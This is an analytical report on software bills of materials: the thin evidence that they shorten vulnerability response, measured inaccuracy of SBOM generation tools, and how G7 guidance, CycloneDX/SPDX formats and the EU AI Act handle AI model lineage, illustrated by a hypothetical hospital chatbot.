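In the 2026 minimum elements, CISA and its partners write that checking SBOMs for a newly reported flaw significantly improves response time "compared to organizations without SBOMs". They give no figure and cite no study for this comparison. The only notes in that part of the document refer to technical specifications for security advisories, and the reference list consists mainly of standards and format descriptions.

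The claim is plausible for the search, because a program can look through a thousand accurate lists faster than someone can write to a thousand suppliers. But the document does not distinguish the search from the rest of the response, and CISA and its partners had five years to look for results before it appeared.

The most relevant research does not provide the missing figure either. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from a September 2024 search. Vulnerability management was the most common use of SBOMs, discussed in 45% of the studies. However, the review's evidence that people use SBOMs for security consists of the growing number of publications, practitioners' statements in surveys and interviews, and counts of projects that have SBOMs. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov,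 Fucci and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on SBOMs is still at an early stage even though governments have mandated them.

Two other studies produced useful measurements but did not measure response time. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) examined SBOMs for projects on GitHub. Among other things, it looked up the listed components in a public vulnerability database and tested how the precision of the version information affected the search results. A hospital could use these findings to judge whether a search would work, but not how much sooner the hospital would finish.

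*Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) describes a small field trial. The researchers added information about known vulnerabilities to the existing SBOMs of 40 active open-source projects, then offered the updated files to the projects' owners to see whether they would accept and use them. Owners who answered a short survey wanted the information to be generated continuously, perhaps by their build tools. The trial could have measured response times if the researchers had kept some projects as a comparison group and followed both groups through the next few vulnerabilities.

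### Comparing projects with and without a tool

Comparing organisations that have SBOMs with those that don't can overstate how much SBOMs speed up the response, because well-run organisations are more likely to have SBOMs and also more likely to respond quickly for other reasons. The organisations that responded well to Log4j had inventories and trained staff, and organisations like these would probably adopt SBOMs early.

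An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 well-run hospitals find any flawed component in 2 days and 100 badly run ones take 20, whether or not they have SBOMs. Suppose also that 80 of the well-run hospitals have SBOMs, but only 20 of the badly run ones do.

- Average search with an SBOM: (80 × 2 + 20 × 20) ÷ 100 = 5.6 days
- Average search without one: (20 × 2 + 80 × 20) ÷ 100 = 16.4 days

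A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that SBOMs cut search time by two-thirds.

Nocera, Vegas and colleagues (2025) tried to address this problem in *Software Composition Analysis and Supply Chain Security in Apache Projects* by studying OWASP Dependency-Check, a free program that identifies a project's components and looks them up in the US vulnerability database. The program automates much the same search that an SBOM supports, though it is not itself an SBOM. The researchers began with 298 active Apache Software Foundation Java projects, of which 39 had added the program. They removed inactive and unsuitable projects, then matched adopters with non-adopters of similar age and number of components, which left 18 adopters and 80 non-adopters.

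The researchers followed every project for 264 days, starting just before adoption for those that adopted Dependency-Check. They counted known vulnerabilities at the beginning and end with a different scanner, because using Dependency-Check would have favoured the projects already using it.

Over the period, vulnerabilities fell by an average of 3.4 per project among adopters and rose by 0.75 among non-adopters, a difference of about 4.1 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.9). High-severity vulnerabilities fell, low-severity ones rose slightly, and there was no statistically clear effect on critical ones. The researchers conclude that the program caused the overall reduction but describe its practical effect as generally small.

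It is probably too strong to say that adding a scanner caused the difference between the groups. Matching on age and size makes the groups more alike, but it cannot account for how much a team cares about security. A team may add a scanner in the same month that it decides to clean up its old components, and it might have done the clean-up without the scanner. The matched groups also still differed in their numbers of components. Adjusting for that barely changed the estimate but moved one end of the interval to 0.1, very close to no effect.

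The sample was also small. Results for the 18 adopters varied so widely (a standard deviation of 17 around an average fall of 3.4) that one or two projects may account for much of the difference. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 395 projects to detect a small effect reliably. The comparison may also understate how useful the program is, because the researchers checked only for this one program and some "non-adopters" may have been using a different scanner.

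Even if the result holds, it is about developers who maintain their own code and can change a component themselves, which the hospital cannot do with ward-chat. A count of vulnerabilities after 264 days also does not show how quickly a team responded to any particular one.

### Comparing before and after

Security companies' published figures show that fixes are taking longer. Security MEA's *Half Of Organizations Struggle With Critical Security Debt* reports data from Veracode, which sells software security testing, on 1.3 million applications. In that data, the average time to fix a flaw rose from 171 to 252 days over five years, a period that includes the early years of official SBOM promotion.

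The rise in Veracode's average is no evidence that SBOMs slowed the response to vulnerabilities. Over the same years, Veracode's customers may have changed, their software probably came to contain more components, and better scanners may have reported more flaws for the same staff to fix. For the same reasons, a fall in the average would not have been evidence that SBOMs helped. The figures are weak evidence even of the trend, partly because Veracode has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is serious.

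Vendor data are a little more useful for showing how long the later steps can take. Resilient Cyber's *2024 state of the software supply* summarises a report by Sonatype, another company that sells tools for managing components. The report gives average fix times of 200 to 250 days even for critical vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE (2024) adds that 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions almost three years after disclosure, although fixed versions were available, and that 95% of the vulnerable open-source components had a safer version available. If these numbers are even roughly right, many responses look like the slow-supplier case in the table, where a perfect SBOM cuts the total time by 5%.

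Medical devices seem better suited to a before-and-after comparison, because the American SBOM requirement took effect on a known date in March 2023. But the same law also required manufacturers to plan for vulnerabilities and make patches available, and the patch requirement would explain any faster fixes after 2023 at least as well as the SBOM would. The SBOM also goes to the FDA, so a hospital would take as long as before to find a flawed component unless the manufacturer chose to share the list.

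### How to isolate the effect of a mandate

None of the comparisons described here isolates the effect of an SBOM on response time, let alone the effect of a rule requiring one. The two effects may differ because a mandate brings in organisations that would not have made an SBOM by choice. If they produce poor ones just to comply, they could benefit less than voluntary adopters do. They could also benefit more if they are badly organised, because such companies have the longest searches to shorten.

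A US agency that buys a lot of software can choose which contracts include an SBOM clause, so it could measure the clause's effect directly. For example, it could take 400 suppliers whose contracts were due for renewal and add the clause for 200 of them, chosen at random, keeping all other terms the same. Random selection would tend to spread well-run suppliers evenly across both groups. The agency's own security team would handle every product, so differences between buyers could not distort the result.

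When a serious flaw appeared in a common component, the team would record when it knew whether each product was affected, when it had protected the product in some way, and when it had installed the fix. The first time should show whether SBOMs shorten the search, and the other two should show whether a shorter search means products are protected and fixed sooner. The agency would also have to examine a sample of products independently, because searching an incomplete SBOM can be fast but give the wrong answer.

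The analysis should compare all 200 suppliers that had the clause with all 200 that did not, including any that sent a useless SBOM or none at all. Leaving those out would bring back the original problem, since the remaining suppliers would be the better-run ones. It would also overlook poor compliance, which is part of what a mandate produces. However, time saved on products with SBOMs would free staff to search the others, which would narrow the gap between the groups. The agency could allow for this by logging staff hours as well as days for each product.

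Serious flaws in widely used components are unpredictable, so the agency might also run drills in which it names a harmless component and times the search for it. Attacks that plant malicious code in particular versions of a library would be another good opportunity to time searches, because matching the exact version matters so much and a delay of a few hours can be harmful.

The Cyber Resilience Act will be harder to evaluate. Its SBOM duty starts across the European Union on 11 December 2027, so there will be no obvious group of similar manufacturers without the duty. Duties to fix vulnerabilities start the same day, which will make the effects hard to separate. Researchers could compare product types inside and outside the Act's scope, but they would need response times from before that date.

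## Why software component lists come out incomplete

Developers usually generate an SBOM with a tool. Most tools read the files used to install libraries, so they miss code that reached the product some other way. They also follow different rules about which libraries to include. In tests on the same public projects, popular tools produced very different lists, although they did much better when a project kept an exact record of its installed versions.

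### Where tools look for components

Suppose ward-chat 2.4.0 contains the same four libraries as before, plus a small date library that an engineer pasted into the source code and an audio converter that a setup script downloads from its maker's website.

The simplest place to look for components is the manifest, the file where developers list the libraries they want. Ward-chat's manifest might list pagehost as "4.0 or later" and modelrun with no version. The package manager, which downloads and installs libraries, then chooses exact versions and adds formread and unpackit because pagehost and modelrun need them. A tool that reads only the manifest therefore misses formread, unpackit and the exact versions of the other two.

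Zhou and Dacier explain that the package manager automatically writes a lock file, which records the exact version of every library, including transitive dependencies. A tool can also list components during the build, which turns source code into a finished product, or scan the product afterwards.

| What the tool examines | What it finds in ward-chat | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | pagehost and modelrun, perhaps without exact versions | formread, unpackit, the date library and the converter |
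| Lock file | All four libraries, with exact versions | The date library and the converter |
| Build | The libraries that the build system fetches | The date library, and the converter if the setup script runs later |
| Finished product | Packages with recognisable labels, perhaps including the converter | The date library, and any library that lost its label in the build |

Some tools fill the gaps in a manifest by installing the libraries themselves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* that this produces exact-looking versions that the developers never specified. If the supplier shipped unpackit 3.0.1 in March and a tool installs the newest version in June, the SBOM may list the corrected 3.0.2, and the hospital will wrongly believe it is safe. The problem could be common, since 74% of the 660 libraries in 100 Python projects that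 the researchers checked by hand had no explicit version.

### Why tools produce different lists

Wang and colleagues ran six free tools on 3,287 popular GitHub repositories in October 2024 and again, with updated tools, a year later. This gave them 55,444 SBOMs. For each pair of tools, they divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list. In the first round, average agreement was 7.8% for C and C++ projects, 12.8% for Java and 10.1% for Python.

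These figures make the tools look somewhat worse than they are. If one tool lists 100 packages and another lists 20 of them, their agreement is only 20%, even though neither has made a mistake. The study also used a strict matching rule, which required packages to have the same name and similar versions or identifiers. For C and C++, two of the tools (ORT and Microsoft's SBOM Tool) agreed on 76% of packages by name alone but on under 3% by this rule. For most other pairs, the rule made much less difference.

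Updating a tool also changed its results. On average, a tool's 2024 and 2025 lists matched on only about half the packages. A hospital that compares two SBOMs for ward-chat may therefore see differences caused by the supplier's SBOM tool rather than by changes to the product.

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) traced some of the causes. They created fresh lock files for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared them with the output of three tools. The CycloneDX project's cdxgen listed about 99% of the libraries in both languages. Syft listed 44% for JavaScript and 100% for Rust, and Trivy listed 33% and 84%.

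The JavaScript figures are low mainly because Syft and Trivy leave out development dependencies, the libraries that engineers use to build or test a program but that do not run in the finished product. Syft leaves them out for npm, the best-known JavaScript package manager, but includes them for two others. A bug causes Trivy to include some of them. cdxgen's gaps are smaller and come from skipping any lock file in a folder named "examples".

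Leaving out development dependencies can be sensible. The hospital mostly needs to know what runs in ward-chat, and a list full of testing tools would give it irrelevant warnings. But the supplier's security team may want those tools listed, because attackers have targeted them. Prado and colleagues blame the SPDX and CycloneDX standards, which describe in detail how to record a component but not precisely which components to include. They suggest a standard label for each component's scope, so readers can filter the list. The 2026 minimum elements call for all components, but that alone does not settle whether a testing tool counts as a component of ward-chat.

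### How much of each list is right

Agreement between tools does not show which of them is right. For that, *Beyond Compliance* compared four tools with reference lists for 600 projects, 200 in each of three languages. The researchers built the lists with each language's own package tools. This table gives the average share of the real components that each tool found:

| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
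|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's SBOM generator | 57% | 38% | 87% |
| Microsoft's SBOM Tool | 66% | 98% | 80% |
| Trivy | 32% | 55% | 27% |
| Syft | 34% | 37% | 40% |

Microsoft's tool found nearly every Java component but missed a third of the Python ones. The JavaScript sample included only projects with lock files, which probably helped the tools. The tools' lists also contained wrong entries. For Python, only 44% of even the best tool's entries matched the reference list.

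The same study examined 10,000 SBOMs from GitHub's generator, covering ten languages, and found that when a library has no specified version, the generator lists the library but omits everything it depends on. If ward-chat's developers did not specify a version of modelrun, the SBOM would omit unpackit. This gap is particularly misleading because the transitive dependencies that remain all have versions, so a reader would see nothing wrong.

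Supplier names and licences are often missing or wrong. In the 100 Python projects that Wang and colleagues checked, no tool got more than 20% of either right. One tool, ScanCode, found none of the libraries. Half of its SBOMs listed only the project itself, and the other half listed only ScanCode.

The licence result does not hold for every language. In *Beyond Compliance*, GitHub's generator gave the correct licence for 95% of the JavaScript components it found. Supplier names are missing more widely. None of the 10,000 GitHub SBOMs included any, so none met even the 2021 minimum elements, and the three tools that Prado and colleagues tested also left the field empty. A wrong licence may cause legal trouble, but a security team looking for unpackit can manage without licences and usually without supplier names. Missing components and wrong versions hinder that search more.

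Combining tools helps a little. *sbom-unifier* (Moriwaki, Kanda and colleagues, 2026) merged the output of four tools for 90 projects and filled some gaps by inspecting files. Of 39 fields in the SPDX format, 29% were still empty in every project, compared with 40% for the best single tool. The researchers did not check whether the filled fields were correct, and they warn that a wrong value can do more harm than a missing one.

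### Code that no package manager installed

In *Software Dark Matter*, Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias (2026) started with the files in a product instead of its list of packages. They studied popular container images from Docker Hub, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and checked whether package records or the usual rules of SBOM tools could account for each file. On average, 30% of an image's files could not be accounted for in either way. The median was 21%, and every image had some unexplained files.

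The 30% figure is a share of files, not components, so a stray settings file counts as much as a whole library. The researchers also estimated what SBOM tools would recognise without comparing each image with a real SBOM. When they kept only files that the program could apparently reach, or that looked sensitive, about 1% remained. That 1% still included a serious problem, private keys that were identical in every copy of a widely used image for Jenkins, a program that automates software builds.

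Some of the unexplained files come from software that people install by hand, like ward-chat's audio converter. Reddypalle and colleagues cite a study in which Kawaguchi and colleagues examined more than 3,500 Docker Hub images. Just over half contained manually installed packages, and well-known SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of those installations.

The researchers found no unexplained code in the 1,000 most popular projects on Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages. They then selected 4,889 packages whose names suggested they contained other libraries. About 80% of these hid less than a tenth of their dependencies, but 11% hid more than nine-tenths. Java developers often copy a library into their own package, and sometimes rename its parts, to avoid conflicts between versions. A search for Log4j by name could easily miss a copy inside such a package.

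Declared versions can also be wrong. The researchers found 57 Jenkins plugins that contained a different version of a library than their developers had declared.

### The SBOMs that developers publish

Most of these results come from SBOMs that researchers generated for other people's projects. Developers might do better because they know their own products. In *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central*, Gamage, Gonzalez Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found published SBOMs for 7,290 of 1.4 million sampled releases, or 0.5%.

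Nearly all of these SBOMs came from plugins that work with the build system. Of the 13,687 in CycloneDX format, 82% listed the same number of direct dependencies as a public graph of Maven Central. A few were badly wrong. One listed version 2.2.0 of a library where the graph had 3.3.4, and another listed 231 dependencies where the graph had none. Other mismatches were harmless and arose because many SBOMs counted a project's own submodules as dependencies.

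The 82% figure is encouraging but covers only the top level. The graph also relies on what developers declare, so code that somebody copied in by hand would be missing from both sides of the comparison.

Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 repositories and found that 152 of them contained SBOMs developers had made for security or compliance, 620 in total. These SBOMs scored an average of 7.07 out of 10 on an automatic quality test, although 22% listed no licences. The test measures valid formatting and filled-in fields, so an SBOM could score well and still omit half the product's components. An incomplete SBOM can also pass a format check. All six tools that Wang and colleagues studied filled every field that the SPDX or CycloneDX standard makes mandatory, but those fields mostly describe the SBOM itself.

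### What lock files fix

Zhou and Dacier argue that earlier studies got inconsistent results because they gave the tools manifests instead of lock files. They tested Syft and Trivy on 1,936 lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The lock files came from what they call strong package managers, which work out every transitive dependency and record the result. The two tools produced identical lists, which contained all of the nearly 272,000 dependencies and nothing else.

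However, the researchers used the lock files as the answer key, so the test shows only that the tools can read a lock file correctly. It doesn't show that a lock file covers everything in a product, and ward-chat's date library would be missing from both the tools' lists and the answer key. The researchers also compared only names and versions. Both tools returned empty lists for npm lock files, although slightly later versions could read them in the tests by Prado and colleagues. Trivy's 84% on Rust lock files in those tests suggests that versions and settings still matter.

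Even so, lock files make a very large difference. When Prado and colleagues removed them, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. cdxgen's coverage of Rust projects fell from 99% to 3%, partly because it no longer had exact versions to report.

Creating a lock file afterwards does not always work. Zhou and Dacier automatically generated lock files for 96% of the Rust projects that had none, but for only 19% of such Python projects. A new lock file also records the versions available when someone creates it, which may differ from those the supplier shipped.

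### Losses along the supply chain

The Cyber Resilience Act only requires manufacturers to list top-level dependencies. Novikov and colleagues assume that readers will find the deeper levels in each supplier's own SBOM. The hospital would look up modelrun in ward-chat's SBOM, then unpackit in modelrun's SBOM, and so on, but the search could fail at any step.

Suppose that each supplier reports 90% of the components it uses directly, and that one supplier's omissions have nothing to do with another's. The hospital can see a component *n* levels down only if all *n* links leading to it appear in somebody's SBOM:

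visible share = 0.9ⁿ

If ward-chat uses ten components, each of those uses ten more, and so on, the hospital sees the following:

| Level | Components | Visible if suppliers report 90% | Share visible | Share visible if suppliers report 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 100 | 81 | 81% | 36% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 729 | 73% | 22% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 6,561 | 66% | 13% |

More than a quarter of the components three levels down are invisible to the hospital, as are about a third of those four levels down. Over the whole product, the hospital sees 7,380 of 11,110 components, or 66%, because most components are at the deepest level.

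Real products are somewhat protected against this because a popular library is often included by several routes, and the hospital needs to follow only one of them. If unpackit were at level two on two separate routes, the chance of seeing it would rise from 81% to 96%. But the 90% assumption is optimistic, because so few releases on Maven Central come with an SBOM.

A supplier with a good lock file can list all its transitive dependencies itself, as the 2026 minimum elements call for, instead of relying on a chain of suppliers. This matters a lot in JavaScript, where the projects studied in *Beyond Compliance* averaged 1,143 dependencies, about 90% of them transitive.

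Ward-chat's supplier has no lock file for the ancestors of the language model it downloaded. To trace the chatbot back to the faulty patient dialogues, the hospital needs records from the supplier, the user who compressed the model, the hobbyist who merged it and the start-up. If each of them independently has a 90% chance of having recorded the relevant link, the chance that the hospital can trace the whole path is about 66%.

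### Whether buyers can expect accurate data

The measurements do not support CISA's statement that recipients can expect accurate data, at least as a description of current practice. When Wang and colleagues repeated their tests in October 2025, average agreement between tools was 6.8% for C and C++, 8.7% for Java and 8.4% for Python, each slightly lower than the year before.

The statement makes more sense as a standard for suppliers. It is fair to expect them to provide component names and versions where lock files exist, and they can ask their engineers about pasted code that no outside tool would recognise.

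### Making the record during production

Lock files work well because the package manager records each version as it selects it, so nobody has to work out the versions later. The most useful lesson for AI models is probably that the program that trains, merges or compresses a model should record its inputs as it uses them.

Automatic records still miss anything that bypasses the program making them. Some Jenkins developers put libraries directly into their plugins, and SBOM tools that rely on the build system's declarations omit those files. Reddypalle and colleagues therefore recommend basing SBOMs on signed records of what each build step did, and checking the finished product for unexplained files before publishing the list. They tried their check at a company with about 9,000 engineers, where automated setup scripts were the main source of such files. The company then packaged the files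 properly and added a similar check to its process.

In the hospital's case, the hobbyist's merging program could automatically record both parent models. The start-up's training program could record the name and hash of the file of patient dialogues, but not that the writer model had produced them, because it would receive them as ordinary text. The start-up would have to record that when it generated the dialogues.

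## What laws and guidance now ask AI developers to record

In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published the most detailed official list of what an AI bill of materials should contain, but it is voluntary. The binding rules, in the European Union and California, deal mainly with training data, and the EU's duties for model makers exempt almost everyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses another developer's model. Even if everyone behind the hospital chatbot followed every rule now in force, the hospital might never learn that the writer model had produced the patient dialogues.

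### The G7 guidance

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), CISA and the agencies of the other five G7 countries published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group drew it up between August 2025 and February 2026, filling in an outline from June 2025, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*. The text states that its elements, which add to those of an ordinary SBOM, are "not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. A note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), suggests that following the guidance could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act.

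The guidance has 50 fields in seven groups, which it calls clusters:

| Cluster | Fields | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself: author, date, format, tool, and how components relate |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: components, producer, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model: name, identifier, hash, description, training, licence |
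| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset: content, origin, hash, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

Most of the information needed for a lineage record is in the model and dataset clusters. The "model description" field covers a model's capabilities, known limitations and lineage. Lineage includes predecessor models "used for distillation or finetuning" and any known derivative models. A separate field, "model training properties", describes the training techniques from the first stage to the last. As an example entry, the guidance gives a link to documentation such as a model card, the page of information that a developer publishes with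 a model.

For datasets, the "provenance" field covers the sources, the creator, the collection method, and the cleaning and labelling steps. If the data is synthetic, the author should also record how it was generated. Another field holds the dataset's hash. The "dependency relationship" field lists the software used to make and maintain the dataset, and should show when one dataset derives largely from another.

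These fields are broader than Hugging Face's four relations to a base model because they include distillation. A start-up that followed the guidance would record the writer model twice, as a predecessor of the conversation model and as the source of the synthetic dialogues. The lineage wording omits merging and quantization, although most authors would presumably treat the two parents of a merge as predecessors.

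The guidance is less clear about how much of a model's ancestry to record. The Models cluster identifies the models that the AI system uses, and ward-chat uses only the compressed model. That model's ancestors therefore appear only in its description, and the guidance does not specify how many generations to include. A supplier could write "four-bit version of the merged model" and stop there, much as a software supplier could once list only the top-level dependencies.

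India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, covered AI ten months earlier, in July 2025, when version 2.0 of its technical guidelines on bills of materials extended its software guidance to AI models, cryptography and hardware. The guidelines are for government bodies, public-sector organisations, essential services and companies that export software. They are recommendations too, and the AI part also suggests listing data sources and software dependencies alongside the model.

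### Which lineage fields a program can search

The G7 lineage fields differ a lot in how well they would support an automatic search:

| Field | Likely content | Whether a program can search it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | A PURL, CPE or similar name | Yes, for the model inside the product |
| Model hash value | A hash of the weights file | Yes, but it finds only exact copies |
| Model description (lineage) | Free text | Not reliably |
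| Model training properties | A link to documentation | Not without opening and interpreting the page |
| Dataset identifier | A web address | Yes, if everyone uses the same address |
| Dataset hash | A hash of the dataset file | Yes, but it finds only exact copies |
| Dataset provenance | A description of sources, methods and creator | Mostly not |
| Dataset dependency relationship | Names of software and source datasets | Only if authors use standard identifiers |

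A program can therefore identify the model in a product more easily than it can trace where that model came from. This weakness should have been anticipated from experience with SBOMs. Free text is prone to the same inconsistent descriptions and missing versions that the Cyber Safety Review Board found in SBOMs. If the compressed model's description reads "a small build of my favourite medical merge", a search for the conversation model will not find it. A language model could read thousands of such descriptions, but it could not recover a name the author left out.

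The guidance leaves implementation details to others, so a file format could still give predecessor models a structured field. One of the guidance's own metadata fields, the "SBOM dependency relationship", could also record them. This field records that one component includes another, or that "Component A is largely derived from Component B", and its stated purpose is to document forked or patched software. The guidance elsewhere treats a model as a software component, so an author could use the field to link the conversation model to the base model. But nothing connects the field to the lineage text in the model description, and two careful authors may well record the same parent in different places.

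There is also a small gap in the hashes, because a dataset's hash, unlike a model's, does not come with a field naming the algorithm that produced it. Two developers who hashed the same dialogues with different algorithms would get different values, and a reader might conclude that they had used different data.

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that an SBOM for AI reduces response times to vulnerabilities, but it offers no measurement. The more cautious joint guidance says that an SBOM for AI is not enough alone and must be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories, which hardly exist yet for model defects in the form they do for software.

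### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent models

Both main SBOM formats can already store a model's parents in a form that a program can search. CycloneDX lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model", and a dataset can be a component of type "data". A model component may contain a model card with sections for its architecture, training datasets and limitations. CycloneDX also has a general feature called a pedigree, designed for modified software, which lists a component's ancestors. A minimal entry for the chatbot's model might look like this:

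```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "compressed-model",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example/compressed-model@7c1e",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "merged-model",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example/merged-model@b094"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Each ancestor is a full component, so it can have its own hash and ancestors, back to the base model.

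SPDX 3 records the same facts as named relationships between separate entries. The conversation model would be "descendantOf" the base model and "trainedOn" the patient dialogues. AI models and datasets have separate sets of fields, which cover details such as the model's type and limitations and how the data was collected. Much of the remaining information about training goes into free text. "descendantOf" doesn't specify whether the developer fine-tuned, merged or compressed the ancestor, and an author would have to decide whether the writer model counts as an ancestor.

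Tool builders don't always use these structured links. In GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a contributor to sbomqs, a program that scores SBOMs, proposed a way to check CycloneDX files against BSI's earlier list of AI elements. The proposal puts details of a model's creation in the model card or in "properties", a general-purpose space for extra names and values. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* adds its own fields to CycloneDX 1.5, including "modelReference" for the hash of a model file and "trainingDataSource" for a structured description of the data. A search program must be set up in advance to look for such fields, so a hospital receiving SBOMs from both kinds of author could miss a shared ancestor that each had recorded correctly.

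The custom fields do have the advantage that software fills in much of the record automatically. The researchers tested their system on a cancer-prediction workflow in a simulated secure research environment, comparing it with manual logging and ordinary SBOM generation, and reported a 63% reduction in manual oversight. That result covers the labour saved in one workflow and doesn't show that the software could discover where a downloaded model came from.

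### The chatbot's record filled in

Suppose ward-chat's supplier decides to follow the G7 guidance. It visits the public page of each model in the chain. The user who compressed the model named the merged model, the hobbyist named both parents, and both parents' pages name the base model. The university group linked to its exam questions. The start-up's page says only that it trained an adapter on "50,000 patient conversations". This is a fairly well-documented chain, and the supplier could fill in the main fields as follows:

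| G7 field | What the supplier can enter | Where it comes from, or why it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System name and version | ward-chat 2.4.0 | The supplier's own product |
| Intended application area | Healthcare; answers patients' questions about surgery | The supplier's own product |
| Model name and producer | Compressed model; a username | The download page; real name unknown |
| Model hash value | A hash of the downloaded file | The supplier computes it |
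| Model description: lineage | Compressed from the merged model, which combines the medical and conversation models, both made from the base model | The models' pages |
| Model description: distillation | Unknown | The start-up's page does not mention the writer model |
| Model training properties | Links to the models' pages | Settings for the adapter unknown |
| Exam questions: identifier and provenance | A web address and the university's description | The medical model's page |
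| Patient dialogues: content | "Patient conversations" | The conversation model's page |
| Patient dialogues: hash and licence | Unknown | The start-up never published the file |
| Patient dialogues: provenance | Unknown | The start-up did not explain how it obtained them |
| Base model's training data | A link to the laboratory's summary | The full list is unknown |
| Vulnerability referencing | Nothing to link to | Nobody keeps a list of this model's defects |

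The hospital can at least see that the blank entries are missing information. The entry for the dialogues' content is more dangerous because it looks complete. A supplier that reads "patient conversations" may reasonably assume that real patients took part, and mark the dataset as containing medical records. The supplier also has no reason to write "unknown" beside distillation unless it suspects that any took place. It would more likely leave out the model that wrote the dialogues and consider the lineage finished.

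Only the start-up could correct this. A law may require it to do so, depending on where it offers the model and, in Europe, on how much computing power it used.

### The documentation duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The "provider" is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The current text of European Commission's *Article 53* gives providers four duties:

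- They must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request.
- They must give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems.
- They must have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following an official template.

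The first two duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. This exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of exempt models must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

The information that providers give to companies further down the chain is the closest equivalent to an SBOM. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what it must include, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence, and the "type and provenance" of its training data. It doesn't list parent models. The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show compliance, partly fills this gap. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) comes with a form on which providers name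 any earlier general-purpose models they modified. The Commission's template for the public summary also has a section on synthetic data, which covers the models that generated it. On paper, a provider in the start-up's position would therefore have to reveal the writer model.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The start-up is almost certainly not a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

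A rough calculation shows how high that threshold is. Engineers commonly estimate training compute with this formula, where a token is a word or part of a word:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the base model has 7 billion parameters and the laboratory trained it on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²³ operations

This is above 10²³, the level at which the Commission generally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose. One-third of it is 1.4 × 10²³. Now suppose each of the 50,000 dialogues is 500 tokens long and the start-up went through them three times, making 75 million tokens:

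6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The start-up would have had to do about 44,000 times as much training to become a provider. The real gap is wider, because the formula slightly overstates the computing needed to train an adapter. Merging and quantizing a model take far less computing than training the adapter.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines set fallback thresholds for modifiers who cannot know or estimate the original figure. For a model without systemic risk, the fallback is one-third of 10²³ operations, still about 10,000 times what the start-up used.

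The Commission set the threshold high so that developers could build on existing models without excessive paperwork. Compute is a sensible measure for finding the few modifications that make a model substantially new, but it is a poor guide to which modifications can introduce a defect, because training a model on a few hundred wrong dosing intervals for painkillers takes almost no computing. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

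In the hospital's case, the laboratory does not have to document its model for ward-chat's supplier, because it gave the model away. The university group, the start-up, the hobbyist and the user who compressed the model are not providers. The rules require only one lineage document from these five parties, the laboratory's public summary, which describes data from before the dialogues existed.

Another part of the Act may eventually help. If ward-chat counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, it will also be a "high-risk" AI system, and the supplier's technical file will have to describe the system's training data and its use of other companies' pre-trained models. The file is for regulators rather than hospitals, and the supplier can include only what it has managed to find out.

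### The AI Act in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

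The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for many systems and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments extended simplified documentation templates to companies with up to about 750 employees. They also gave the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This last change does not affect Ward-chat's supplier, which built on someone else's model.

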